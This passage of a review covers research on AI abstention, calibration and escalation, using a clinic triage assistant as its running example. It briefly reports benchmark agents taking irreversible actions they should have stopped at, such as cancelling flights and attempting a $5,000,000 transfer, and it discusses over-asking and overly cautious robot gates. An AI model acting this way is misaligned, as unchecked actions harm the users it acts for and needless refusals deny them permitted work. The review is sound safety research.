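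The average errors were below the limit, but one comparison suggests that some individual test results exceeded it. With a 25% limit and another model, Vicuna-13B, the exact bound kept 79% of right answers, while a looser bound kept 92%. A looser bound can't keep more answers from the same questions, so the difference must come from the results counted as zero, of which the exact bound must have had at least 13 among its 100 divisions. This doesn't prove that the guarantee failed, because errors in a finite test set can exceed the limit by chance even when the true error rate is within it. A clinic that audits its assistant on a new batch of messages should expect the same kind of variation.

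### Calibration and the choice of score

Pang and colleagues' gate releases or withholds answers. They tested how much of its benefit comes from calibration and how much from the score. They used four sets of factual questions, including ambiguous questions (ASQA and AmbigQA) and questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA). They measured error on a scale from 0, for an answer that matches a reference answer in meaning, to 1, for an unrelated answer.

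When a language model scored the answers and fixed thresholds determined which to release, the released answers had only 9% to 13% less error than the withheld ones. Calibrating the threshold for the same scores, with average error limited to 0.20, increased this reduction to 46.5%. The reduction was 86.0% with a calibrated agreement score, which measures how closely an answer's meaning matches the other sampled answers. With a limit of 0.01, the two calibrated scores performed about equally well, with reductions of 98.9% for the judge score and 97.9% for the agreement score.

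These reductions don't show how many answers the gate released, so it may have let through only a few easy ones. The researchers also deliberately added noise to the answers, and an answer unlike all the others is much easier to catch than a plausible mistake that most of the samples share.

### Five versions of one model

Manchingal and colleagues take the second approach with their credal language models. They train five *adapters* for one language model, each a small set of extra weights that changes the model's output. The adapters modify different parts of the model, and each is trained on a different random sample of the training questions. They represent five ways the same training could reasonably have turned out. An answer's lower and upper probabilities are the smallest and largest it gets with any of the adapters.

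For multiple-choice questions, the system applies interval dominance to the first word of the answer, which is normally the letter of an option, and answers if only one option remains.

Open questions are harder because the adapters may word the same answer differently. In one example, a passage about Diwali mentions "special holiday meals", and the question is what people make for the event. The adapters' probabilities for "special" as the first word ranged from 3% to 94%, mainly because two of them gave "Special" with a capital letter a higher probability. Four possible first words remained, so the system couldn't choose one.

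*Credal decoding* avoids this by writing out whole answers. It extends up to eight partial answers at once, one piece at a time, and records their probability under each adapter. It drops a partial answer when its upper probability falls below the lower probability of the best finished answer, because no continuation could then overtake that answer. In the Diwali example, it finished nine answers, which merged into five once the system ignored capitals, punctuation and articles.

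The adapters then classify whether pairs of answers mean the same thing in reply to the question. An answer joins a group only if all five adapters classify it as matching the group's most probable member. Here all five answers formed one group, and the adapters assigned it probabilities between 77.6% and 87.2%.

The remaining 12.8% to 22.4% is *unexplored probability*, which belongs to answers the search did not generate. Because those answers could have any meaning, the system adds each adapter's unexplored probability to its probability for every meaning before taking the upper bound. Suppose one meaning has a lower probability of 45%, and an adapter gives a rival meaning 30% and has 20% unexplored. The rival's upper probability is then at least 50%, which is above 45%, so the system does not answer.

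The system also requires the chosen meaning's lower probability to be at least the largest unexplored probability. Otherwise, an unexplored meaning could be the most probable. In the Diwali example, 77.6% is well above 22.4%, so the system answers.

### How often the credal model answers

Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. CoQA contains conversational questions about a passage, and OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge are multiple-choice science tests. The ranges cover the results for the three models.

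| Questions | Answer rate | Right when answering | Sets containing the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA, correct passage | 31–48% | 91–96% | 87–90% |
| CoQA, corrupted passage | 4–8% | 22–33% | 24–28% |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 24–46% | 95–96% | 76–88% |
| TriviaQA, correct passage | 1–6% | 94–100% | 86–91% |
| OpenBookQA | 83–91% | 95–98% | 96–98% |
| ARC-Challenge | 73–89% | 91–93% | 89–93% |

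On TriviaQA with a passage, the system abstained on nearly every question, although its best answer was right 76% to 86% of the time. One adapter wrote its answers in lower case while the others used capitals, and the search left almost 80% of the probability unexplored. A clinic with this problem would send nearly every message to a nurse because its models capitalize answers differently.

Including the unexplored probability makes the answers more reliable. Leaving it out for Llama-3.1-8B on CoQA raised the answer rate from 40.4% to 66.0% but lowered accuracy from 95% to 90%. These figures imply that only about 82% of the additional answers were right.

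Much of the credal method's advantage over the original model seems to come from training the adapters, since simpler methods that use them do almost as well. The researchers ranked CoQA questions by each method's confidence and checked the top 200. With Gemma-2-9B, the original model got 159 right, a method using one adapter got 167, averaging all five got 169, and the credal method, which uses their lower probabilities, got 170. The credal method had a clearer advantage with Qwen2.5-7B, getting 165 right compared with 158 for the best score based on averaging. On TriviaQA with a passage, averaging did better than the credal method for all three models.

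### When the passage is wrong

The researchers then corrupted the CoQA passages so that they no longer supported the right answers. With the same settings, the answer rate fell from 31–48% to 4–8%. The adapters spread their probability over many more possible answers, so the unexplored part grew and few answers could still pass the test.

Other methods also answered fewer questions when the passages were corrupted. The researchers set each method's threshold so that it answered as many questions with correct passages as the credal rule did. With corrupted passages, the averaged adapters answered up to 8% of questions, and the original model up to 16%. The credal rule answered fewer of these questions than the averaged adapters did for two of the three models.

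The few answers that the credal rule still gave were mostly wrong. The published percentages imply these totals for the three models:

| | Correct passages | Corrupted passages |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 750 | 750 |
| Answers given | 297 | 37 |
| Wrong answers | 17 | 26 |
| Overall error rate | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| Selective risk | 6% | 70% |

The system kept the overall error rate low by abstaining, but a patient who received one of the 37 answers would have been badly misled. A clinic should therefore treat a sudden fall in the answer rate as a warning that something is wrong with the assistant's information, and stop the assistant from answering until someone finds the cause.

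On OpenBookQA, corrupting the supporting fact lowered the share of questions the models answered only from 87–92% to 65–71%, and 89–96% of those answers were still correct. The models could probably have answered many of these questions without the supporting fact. A wrong document therefore seems most dangerous when the model has no other source for the answer, as with questions about a patient's medical record.

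### The missing guarantee

The calibrated thresholds have a finite-sample error guarantee, provided that new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, but the credal rule has no such guarantee. The lower probability is only the smallest of five model outputs, so the true chance of being right can be lower. The researchers checked this on the multiple-choice tests by grouping questions with similar probabilities. The observed accuracy fell between the average bounds in 24 of 30 groups and below the lower bound in the other six.

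Manchingal and colleagues present the rule's lack of a threshold as an advantage, because nobody has to tune one. In practice, the rule made the same decision as a 50% threshold on all but 9 of 2,250 questions. That threshold comes from setting κ = 1 in κ/(1+κ), which assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. This is a poor default for a clinic, where the harm can be far greater than the benefit.

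The clinic could set a higher κ instead. On CoQA, Llama answered 54% of questions with 93% accuracy at κ = 0.5, and 16% with no errors at κ = 4. But that 16% is only 40 answers, so the true error rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

A developer can add a guarantee by testing the rule as a whole. Llama gave 101 answers to the CoQA questions with correct passages, and 5 were wrong. The researchers had fixed the settings beforehand on other questions, so an exact binomial bound applies and gives 95% confidence that at most about 10% of its answers to similar questions are wrong. The developer could also use the lower probability as a score and calibrate its threshold as *COIN* does. Neither guarantee would cover corrupted passages unless they were as common in the test data as in actual use, so the adapters' greater disagreement when a passage is wrong would still be useful.

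### Agreement on harmful requests

Agreement between the adapters does not show that a request is safe. Manchingal and colleagues gave the system 250 harmful requests and 250 ordinary instructions. With Gemma, the system committed to an answer for 97.2% of the harmful requests and 38.4% of the ordinary ones. The rates were 71.6% and 30.4% for Llama, and 33.2% and 22.8% for Qwen.

The committed answers to harmful requests were refusals. Safety training had made refusal the obvious response, so the adapters agreed on it, whereas an ordinary instruction can have many good responses. A system that used disagreement to detect harmful requests would therefore have flagged the wrong ones. The original models' entropy was also lower on the harmful requests.

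High agreement means the model is consistent with itself. If a model had been trained to comply with a dangerous request, its adapters might agree just as strongly on a harmful answer. The clinic's assistant therefore needs a separate check on how its answers would affect a patient.

### Giving a less specific answer

When the candidate answers differ only in a detail, the system can leave that detail out. The model whose candidate answers for BSkyB's digital launch were "1998" and "1 October 1998" could have answered "1998", which is robust because it is true if either candidate is.

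The same approach can work when models disagree about the cause of a problem. Suppose two models give the clinic's dizzy patient these probabilities:

| | Emergency | Drug side effect | Harmless | Not an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 5% | 75% | 20% | 95% |
| Second model | 5% | 20% | 75% | 95% |

Each of the two likelier causes has a lower probability of only 20%, but "not an emergency" has a lower probability of 95%, so the assistant could give that answer even if its threshold were 90%. To get the 95%, it has to add the two causes' probabilities within each model and then take the minimum across models. Adding the two lower probabilities would give only 40%.

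Calibration can determine how much detail to leave out. Manchingal and colleagues describe a 2024 method by Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto that gradually makes an answer less specific to obtain a guarantee of correctness. The method suits conformal risk control because removing detail from a true answer can't make it false, so the error never rises as the threshold gets stricter.

Wang and colleagues object that removing doubtful claims can also remove many correct ones and leave a vague answer. Whether that matters depends on how the answer will be used. "Not an emergency" is specific enough to support a same-day appointment, but no decision could be based on "you may be unwell." The clinic could require every answer to be specific enough to determine which action to take, and send the message to a nurse if no answer is.

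Benchmarks can also reward vagueness. The tests of credal language models counted an open answer as right if the reference answer contained it, so "Meals" would be a right answer to the Diwali question. A fair test of less specific answers would have to measure their usefulness as well as their accuracy.

### Answers that the model never produces

Like a conformal set, a credal set can't include a right answer that was never among the candidates. In a preliminary test with three adapters on CoQA, the right answer was among the candidates for 82.6% of questions when the search followed four partial answers at a time. Following 16 raised this to only 85.2%, while the number of search steps per question rose from 36 to 129.

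On TriviaQA with correct passages, almost 80% of the probability was unexplored, but the sets missed the right answer for only 9% to 14% of questions. The unexplored probability is therefore not an estimate of this risk. Much of it presumably belonged to other wordings of answers that the system had already found.

A system that draws random samples can use the standard Good-Turing estimate, which takes the share of samples whose meaning appears only once as the chance that the next sample will have a new meaning. If seven of ten samples have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, the estimate is 10%. Manchingal and colleagues also mention a 2026 method by McCabe and colleagues that estimates how many meanings a model could produce and corrects the entropy for those not yet sampled. Like the unexplored probability, these estimates describe the model's output, not whether it is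 true. If a model repeats the same falsehood ten times, the estimated chance of a new meaning is zero.

A developer needs labelled questions to estimate the chance that the right answer is missing from a set of sampled answers. The developer could sample ten answers to each of 500 questions and count the questions where none of the ten is right. If there were 40, a binomial bound like the one in *SAFER* would put the missing-state probability β at no more than about 10% with 95% confidence.

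If β, the unexplored probability, remains too high, the credal system adds an "unseen" option to the set to signal that its list may be incomplete. A nurse who sees that option knows not to choose only from the listed answers.

### Shared errors and unreliable grading

The five adapters modify the same underlying model, so they can agree on a falsehood it had already learned. Manchingal and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, but they often learn from similar text. For a medical question, a drug reference or the patient's record would be a more independent check.

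A calibrated threshold can't detect a confident falsehood in a single case either, but calibration on labelled questions accounts for how common such errors are. The credal rule makes no such adjustment, so shared errors go unnoticed until someone tests it. This is a strong reason to prefer calibration when a clinic has suitable labelled messages.

Calibration works only if the labels are right, and automatic grading can be very inaccurate. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues checked by hand how two common measures of word overlap graded 100 answers from Temporal Sequences. One misgraded 45 and the other 13, partly because the model often wrote a long explanation while the reference answer was only a time. They then used a language model as the grader, which made 4 mistakes after they adjusted its threshold.

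If a grader marks right answers as wrong, the system looks worse than it is and abstains too often. If it marks wrong answers as right, the true error rate can exceed the limit. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues calculate that their grader could make the error rate look up to 5 percentage points too low. The true error rate on Temporal Sequences could therefore be as high as 8.5%, rather than the observed 3.5%, which would put it above the 5% limit.

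In the credal tests, at least some grading mistakes erred on the safer side. The researchers looked at 40 questions where the adapters grouped together answers that the grader marked differently. In 31 of them, the grader failed to recognize a right answer, such as "Five" when the reference was "5". In another 7, the adapters wrongly grouped answers that differed in detail, such as "a friend of his" and "a man named Stephens".

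In its main tests on open questions, *COIN* counted an answer as right if it was similar enough to the reference sentence. This criterion could be dangerous in medicine, where two sentences can be nearly identical but give different doses.

The models in all these tests are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. A stronger model could have very different answer rates. It would make fewer mistakes on these questions, so researchers would need harder ones to test whether agreement still separates right answers from wrong ones. The credal method requires training adapters and reading the full word probabilities, which developers of closed models rarely allow. A clinic using a closed model could still sample several answers and calibrate a score based on how well they agree.

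## Trials with robots and software agents that ask or hand over

Unlike a wrong answer in a quiz, a robot's misreading of an instruction can cause damage, for example if it puts a metal bowl in a microwave. Trials with robots and software agents test what happens when a system can act but can also ask a person for help or hand over the task. They also count asking as a drawback, since a robot that asks about every step saves nobody any work.

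### Asking when more than one plan remains

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) tested KnowNo, an early system of this kind, on real robot arms. A language model reads an instruction such as "place the bowl in the microwave" and suggests four possible next steps. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then assigns a probability to each option, and split conformal prediction, calibrated on 400 labelled scenarios, determines which options stay in the set. If only one stays, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

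If the person always chooses correctly, the set's coverage limits planning errors. For multi-step tasks, Ren and colleagues calibrate on whole sequences, so the guarantee applies to the full task.

In one trial, a robot sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, some of which the robot didn't know. In another, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen. The researchers compared KnowNo with Simple Set, which adds options from most to least likely, according to the model's own probabilities, until those probabilities reach a chosen total. They tuned Simple Set to match KnowNo's planning success.

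| Trial | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Food, target 75% | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Food, target 75% | No help | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, target 85% | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, target 85% | No help | 62% | 51% | Never |

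KnowNo came close to its planning targets and asked less often than Simple Set, but it still asked at least once in 92% of the food trials. In the kitchen, the robot completed only 76% of tasks because it sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. The guarantee doesn't cover such failures.

The 87% also includes the person's choices. The robot chose alone in only a third of the kitchen tasks. If all the planning errors happened in those tasks, about 39% of its unaided choices were wrong. The true figure may be much lower, because some errors could have come from tasks where the set held several options but not the right one.

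A robot may not need help even when its set contains several plans. Ren and colleagues give the example of a person who asks for a soda when either the Coke or the Sprite on the table would do. They extended their method so that the set contains at least one acceptable option with the guaranteed probability. But under their rule, the robot still asks for help if both drinks are in the set.

In the clinic, a KnowNo-style assistant faced with {s2, s3} would keep both the appointment and self-care advice as possible plans, so it would ask for help even though the appointment meets the standard in both states. To avoid asking here, it would need a table of utilities as well as a set of plans.

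### Executing, asking or refusing by expected cost

*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) starts from a table in which an instruction to a robot can be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and the robot can execute it, ask about it or refuse. An instruction counts as ambiguous only if its readings lead to different actions. Derner left out test cases that offered a choice between interchangeable pieces of tableware, because a sensible assistant would just pick one.

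| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Infeasible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

These are losses, so lower is better. A needless question has a loss of 1. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a loss of 2 because a person who insists may persuade the robot to follow it. CATWAY picks the action with the lowest expected loss, which extends Chow's rule from two choices to three.

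Suppose an instruction is either clear, with probability p, or unsafe. Executing has an expected loss of 20(1−p), and asking has one of p + 2(1−p). Executing is better when 18(1−p) is less than p, which means p must be above 18/19. The same calculation gives the other thresholds:

| The alternative to "clear" | Execute if "clear" is above | Refuse if "clear" is below |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 83% | Never |
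| Infeasible | 67% | 25% |
| Unsafe | 95% | 40% |

When all four conditions are possible, the robot executes only if

P(clear) > 5 P(ambiguous) + 2 P(infeasible) + 18 P(unsafe),

and refuses only if 4 P(infeasible) + 5 P(unsafe) is above 3. An instruction might be 90% likely to be clear, 4% ambiguous, 2% infeasible and 4% unsafe. The right-hand side of the first rule is then 0.96, so the robot asks. Most of that total comes from the 4% chance of danger.

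As with Chow's rule, an operator can change the penalty for an error without refitting anything. The probabilities are harder to get. CATWAY asks a language model ten times which condition applies, and once more for scores of ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. A regression fitted to 432 labelled household instructions turns these 11 answers into four probabilities.

The ten votes alone were a poor basis for the decision because they were usually unanimous. A standard way to turn votes into probabilities adds a small number ν to the count for each condition, so that no condition gets a probability of zero. After ten votes for "clear", the rule executes only if 10 + ν > 25ν, which means ν < 5/12 (about 0.417). For two of the six model set-ups, the value of ν that best fitted the household data was above this limit, so a gate that used only votes never executed a clear instruction. For one of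 them the fitted value was 0.447, so a small difference in calibration was enough to stop the robot from acting on clear instructions.

Derner then tested the full system, without refitting it, on 441 other household instructions, 181 instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot, and 198 from TRUST-NAV, a smart-home benchmark by other researchers. The tests used small models from three current families, each with and without a reasoning step. The table gives the average loss per instruction.

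| Method | Model calls | Household | New robots | TRUST-NAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 11 | 0.277 | 0.052 | 0.120 |
| KnowNo-style set of conditions | 10 | 0.399 | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| Prompt that states the losses | 1 | 0.573 | 0.173 | 0.187 |
| Prompt that doesn't | 1 | 0.827 | 0.308 | 0.402 |

CATWAY did best on household instructions. Outside that domain, the conformal rule did about as well, so the evidence for calibrating on labelled cases is clearer than the evidence for this particular gate. Telling the model the losses was enough to close much of the gap, with one call instead of 11. Derner did not test whether running that prompt 11 times would close the rest.

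With CATWAY, none of the set-ups executed any of the 142 unsafe instructions, though the true rate for each set-up could still be as high as 2.1% at 95% confidence. The prompt that stated the losses led to four unsafe executions in 852 decisions, too few to show a real difference from CATWAY. CATWAY was also more cautious with clear household instructions, executing only 72% of them, compared with 92% for the plain prompt.

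These were decisions about text, and no robot moved. The human replies to questions were scripted, and the losses reflect Derner's own preferences. Derner also defined the 120 candidate versions of the gate after seeing test results, although the final choice among them used only calibration data. In KnowNo's kitchen trial, success was 11 points lower for finished tasks than for plans, which suggests how much a test on text can miss.

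### Passing judgements up a chain of models

A system can also escalate to a stronger model. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies this to judging which of two model-written texts people would prefer, a common task in AI research. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, the pair goes to a stronger model and then, if necessary, to a third. If none of them is confident enough, the system gives no judgement.

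The user sets a target, for example that at least 90% of the judgements given match the majority of human annotators. Jung and colleagues choose the thresholds with an exact binomial bound and fixed-sequence testing on 500 labelled pairs, so that the target holds with 90% confidence.

The confidence score simulates a panel of five annotators. It averages the model's probabilities over five prompts, each containing examples of a different annotator's past choices. On one set of chat responses, this reduced GPT-4's calibration error from 0.217 to 0.095.

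They repeated the test on 1,000 random splits of the data, using models that are now old. The comparison method picks the loosest threshold at which GPT-4 met the target on the calibration pairs and adds no margin for chance.

| Texts and target | Method | Pairs judged | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 90% | Chain of three models | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Summaries, 90% | GPT-4, no margin | 57.7% | 47.5% |
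| Chat responses, 85% | Chain of three models | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Chat responses, 85% | GPT-4, no margin | 60.9% | 54.4% |

Without the margin, the target was missed about half the time. The margin had little downside here because the chain still judged about as many pairs as GPT-4 did alone. For the chat responses, GPT-4 made only 17.5% of the chain's judgements.

The system left 44% of the summary pairs unjudged, so someone would have to judge those by hand. They would probably be hard for people too. Among the chat responses, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on pairs the system declined, compared with 90% on pairs it judged. A clinic has the same problem if its assistant escalates exactly the messages that nurses disagree about.

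### Fixing the error rate or the handover rate

*LEASH* (Wang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks similar but offers a very different guarantee. A small open model carries out tasks on a computer by clicking and typing. When the small model seems likely to fail, it hands over to Claude Opus 5, which keeps control until the task ends.

LEASH estimates the risk by comparing the small model's internal activity with recordings from about 100 earlier tasks. The score is the squared distance to past successes minus the squared distance to past failures, so it is high when the current state looks more like a failure. LEASH checks the risk before the first action and after every action.

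The developers choose what share of tasks to hand over. Suppose they want to hand over 50% overall and 20% at the start. The later checks must then hand over (50 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 37.5%, of the remaining tasks. LEASH takes the highest score from each recorded run of those tasks and sets the threshold so that 37.5% of these maximum scores are above it. The calculation does not use the agent's failure rate. Wang and colleagues say they target a handover rate because the checks use only the ranking of the scores.

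| | *Trust or Escalate* | LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| The user chooses | The share of judgements that must match people's | The share of tasks to hand over |
| The data then determine | How many cases the system judges | How many tasks fail |
| Guarantee | Yes, with stated confidence | None on failures, and the handover rate is approximate |

Suppose two assistants at the clinic each get 1,000 messages. If they answered every message, the first would get 50 wrong and the second 400. Each has a risk score that ranks every error above every correct answer. If the clinic fixes the handover rate at 30%, the first assistant hands over all 50 messages it would have got wrong and 250 it would have got right. The second hands over 300 it would have got wrong but still gets the other 100 wrong, so 14% of its 700 answers are errors. If the clinic instead limits selective risk to 5%, the first assistant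 can answer everything, while the second has to hand over 369 messages.

A fixed handover rate suits a clinic with a fixed number of nurses, or a company with a fixed budget for a strong model. But it can't show that the answers are safe.

LEASH used its budget well. Wang and colleagues tested it on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, where Opus 5 alone completed 72.9%.

| Small model | Success alone | Tasks handed over | Success with random handover | Success with LEASH |
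|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvoCUA-8B | 42.4% | 45.4% | 60.0% | 67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 37.4% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 73.7% |
| Nemotron-3 | 45.0% | 43.1% | 55.4% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.9% | 51.1% | 63.3% | 69.9% |

The second model did slightly better than Opus alone and cost 19% less. The percentages imply 262 test tasks, so its lead over Opus is only two tasks. Part of its lead over random handover comes from a separate component, in which the small model monitors Opus after a handover and makes it reconsider its next action if the risk score rises. Removing this component lowered success to 67.9% and roughly halved the lead over random handover.

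The failure rates with LEASH ranged from 26% to 34%. According to the published figures, the second model failed 23 of the 94 tasks it kept, which gives a selective risk of 24%. A user who assumed the work was sound because the model had not handed it over would have been wrong about one time in four.

A developer could combine the two approaches by setting the threshold so that the handover rate fits the budget, then testing that threshold on new labelled tasks. If the exact binomial bound on the failure rate exceeded the promised level of risk, the developer would know that the budget was too small.

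### Whether agents notice the warning

KnowNo, CATWAY and LEASH use a separate rule to decide when to stop. Many agents have no such rule and depend on the model itself to detect a problem. *AgentAbstain*, the benchmark with the "clean up my Gmail" example, tests this with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in a pair differ by a single change that makes it wrong to proceed with the second. The agent has to complete the first and either refuse or ask a question in the second, so an agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right.

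The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. All the models date from before mid-2026, so current ones may do better. On average, the 17 models correctly handled 81% of the tasks where they should act and 59% of those where they should stop. In the apartment tasks by Li and colleagues, newer models showed the opposite tendency, asking when they already had enough information. Those prompts presented asking as an option, which may explain part of the difference.

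One might expect a warning to be easier to catch in the instructions than in the middle of a task. The averages over all 17 models don't support this:

| When the warning appears | Problem | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Before acting | A necessary tool is missing | 67% |
| Before acting | A detail is missing from the request | 51% |
| Before acting | The action is ambiguous | 39% |
| Before acting | The stakes are high | 36% |
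| Before acting | The instructions contradict each other | 33% |
| While acting | A tool fails | 56% |
| While acting | A new risk emerges | 55% |
| While acting | Sources conflict | 28% |

The average is 45% for problems visible beforehand and 46% for those that appear during the task. The kind of problem matters much more than when it appears. Agents usually notice when they lack the means to do something, but often overlook contradictions in the instructions or the evidence.

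In 74% of the cases where agents wrongly carried on after a warning appeared during a task, they had already received the warning in a tool's output, so more information would not have helped. The agents were also no more likely to hold back when a task would change something than when it only required a report.

Some agents stopped too late. When asked to cancel a flight and rebook under contradictory conditions, seven models cancelled the flight before noticing the contradiction. Three other models tried to send a $5,000,000 bank transfer, which failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. SafeCommit's targeted probes would help in the flight case if its safety map marked cancelling as unsafe until the agent had confirmed a replacement.

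Robots that answer questions about their surroundings have similar trouble. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"*, collected 500 questions that people would naturally ask a household robot and found that 32.4% lacked information needed to answer them. They then wrote 1,636 unanswerable questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recognized 42.8% of them, while people recognized 91.2%. The gap was largest for questions like "What is on the white cabinet?" in a home with several white cabinets. People recognized 88.6% of these, while no model recognized more than 10.6%. These models are now more than a year old, but the result suggests that a robot should not rely on its language model alone to notice an ambiguous request.

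### Risk and the benefit of stepping in

Even a system that detects trouble perfectly can escalate the wrong cases. A case may be risky but beyond anyone's help, while a less risky one could be fixed with a single question. Suppose the clinic can afford to follow up on only one of these messages:

| Message | Assistant wrong | Wrong after the best follow-up | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't say which tablet the patient took | 30% | 2%, after one question | 28 points |
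| Unusual mix of symptoms | 40% | 25%, after a nurse decides | 15 points |
| Cut off halfway, and the patient can't be reached | 60% | 60%, after a nurse decides | 0 points |

A system that ranked messages by risk would choose the last one, where following up achieves nothing, while a system that ranked them by the benefit of following up would choose the first. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) call this benefit the "intervention advantage" and argue that it matters more than the probability of failure. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar distinction to coding agents. An agent persists too long if it keeps trying after it has enough evidence that a fault is blocking it, and gives up too early if it hands over a fault it could still repair.

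Intervening can also do harm. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when an agent was about to fail. On new tasks, it distinguished steps in failing runs from steps in successful ones with a score of 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. When it predicted failure, the program either undid the agent's last action or warned the agent.

On a set of factual questions, the success rate of one agent, MiniMax-M2.1, fell from 64% to 38.5% at best. The interruptions had derailed many runs that would otherwise have succeeded. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervening repairs, and d the share of successes that it ruins. The change in the success rate is

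pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p is above d/(r + d).

In simulated household tasks, a pilot with 50 tasks gave p = 89%, r = 12% and d = 56%. These values put the threshold at 82%, which is below p, so intervening should help, by about 4.5 points. The actual gain was up to 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.8 points in the full test. However, the estimate of d rests on only about five tasks per run, because so few tasks succeeded without intervention. The clinic would need a larger pilot, especially if its assistant rarely failed, because r would then be estimated from little data.

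Vasudev and colleagues intervened by having the same agent try again. Handing over to someone better should repair more and ruin less, but both rates still matter. In the clinic, d would count the messages that the assistant would have got right but the nurse gets wrong.

The kind of help an agent needs also depends on why it failed. In *Which Failure Does an Intervention Repair?*, Jin, Du and colleagues (2026) compared about 720,000 runs, changing one part of the system at a time. A stronger model repaired failures caused by missing knowledge. Feeding error messages back to the agent worked mainly when the failure had left a visible sign. On one set of questions about a passage, it repaired 76.9% of failures with such a sign and 1.3% of those without. In 59.7% of their comparisons, none of the single changes they tried led to success, so the available help may not be enough in many risky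 cases.

It is less clear whether a system can identify the repairable cases one by one. Jin and colleagues found that escalating individual tasks when there were signs of failure did not beat a simple fixed set-up. Using a pilot with 20 labelled tasks to choose one model for each whole benchmark worked better and cost less than always using the stronger model.

LEASH did gain from choosing task by task, although its score measures only risk. Its published figures suggest that risk was a good guide to benefit because Opus could do most of what the second small model couldn't. Of the 94 tasks that the small model kept, it completed 71 and Opus alone completed 73, so handing them over would have gained almost nothing. Of the 168 tasks it handed over, Opus alone completed 118, while the small model would probably have completed fewer than 40, judging by its overall success without handovers.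 Wang and colleagues acknowledge that risk may be a poor guide when both models struggle with the same tasks. A clinic whose assistant is nearly as good as its nurses would be in that position.

Attempts to estimate the benefit directly have had mixed results. Dong, Li and colleagues (2027), in *Stop or Clarify?*, built a fact-checking system that decides whether to search for more evidence. It looks up similar past cases in which it searched again and calculates how much the evidence and its confidence improved. It then searches if

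risk + estimated benefit − cost

is above a threshold. This improved average accuracy on three sets of claims, but on the smallest, with 300 claims, the improvement could have been chance. The formula also adds risk to benefit, so a very risky case can trigger a search even when past searches in similar cases achieved nothing.

In CATWAY's table, the losses for asking should reflect what happens after the person replies. Derner tested a more direct version, replacing them with the loss from the question itself plus the average later loss measured on 141 calibration cases. Counting both the question and the final decision, the average loss rose from 0.615 to 0.637 on household instructions and barely changed for the new robots. The estimate used one average for each of the four conditions, which may be too coarse to show which questions are worth asking.

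The clinic could measure the benefit more reliably by having the assistant and a nurse decide independently on the same random sample of messages. It could then compare both sets of decisions with what turned out to be wrong with each patient, and look for types of message where the nurse does much better. The sample has to include messages the assistant would normally handle itself, or the clinic would miss the confident mistakes that a nurse could have corrected.

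## Evidence from human reviewers and systems in use

If a nurse and the assistant decide on the same messages independently, the clinic learns how often each is wrong alone. In daily use, though, a nurse who receives an escalated message knows that the assistant abstained, and may also see its candidate answers. Experiments show that this information can change people's decisions, sometimes for the worse.

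### How clinicians respond when an AI system abstains

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients. Each read nine cases based on real patients with acute breathing trouble and decided in each case whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition. A patient could have any combination of the three, or none.

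Clinicians diagnosed the first three cases without AI. For the other six, about half of them saw all of a model's predictions. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction, which the researchers could identify because they knew the right diagnoses. The researchers also withheld some correct predictions, about 11% of the total withheld, because no real system would pick out its errors perfectly. The table covers only the diagnoses where the model's prediction was marked for withholding.

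| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Necessary treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unnecessary treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing the mostly wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points, and withholding them recovered only 5. The remaining 7-point gap could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant. Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones.

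Clinicians may have taken the model's lack of an answer about heart failure as a sign that the patient didn't have it, especially if the same screen listed pneumonia as likely. They may have done so even though they had to tick a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in their practice and by 2 points among those who had. The two groups also differed in age and training, so experience with these tools may not explain the difference.

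The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness could explain part of the change from the baseline. Tiredness can't explain the difference between the two AI groups, because the researchers assigned clinicians to them at random.

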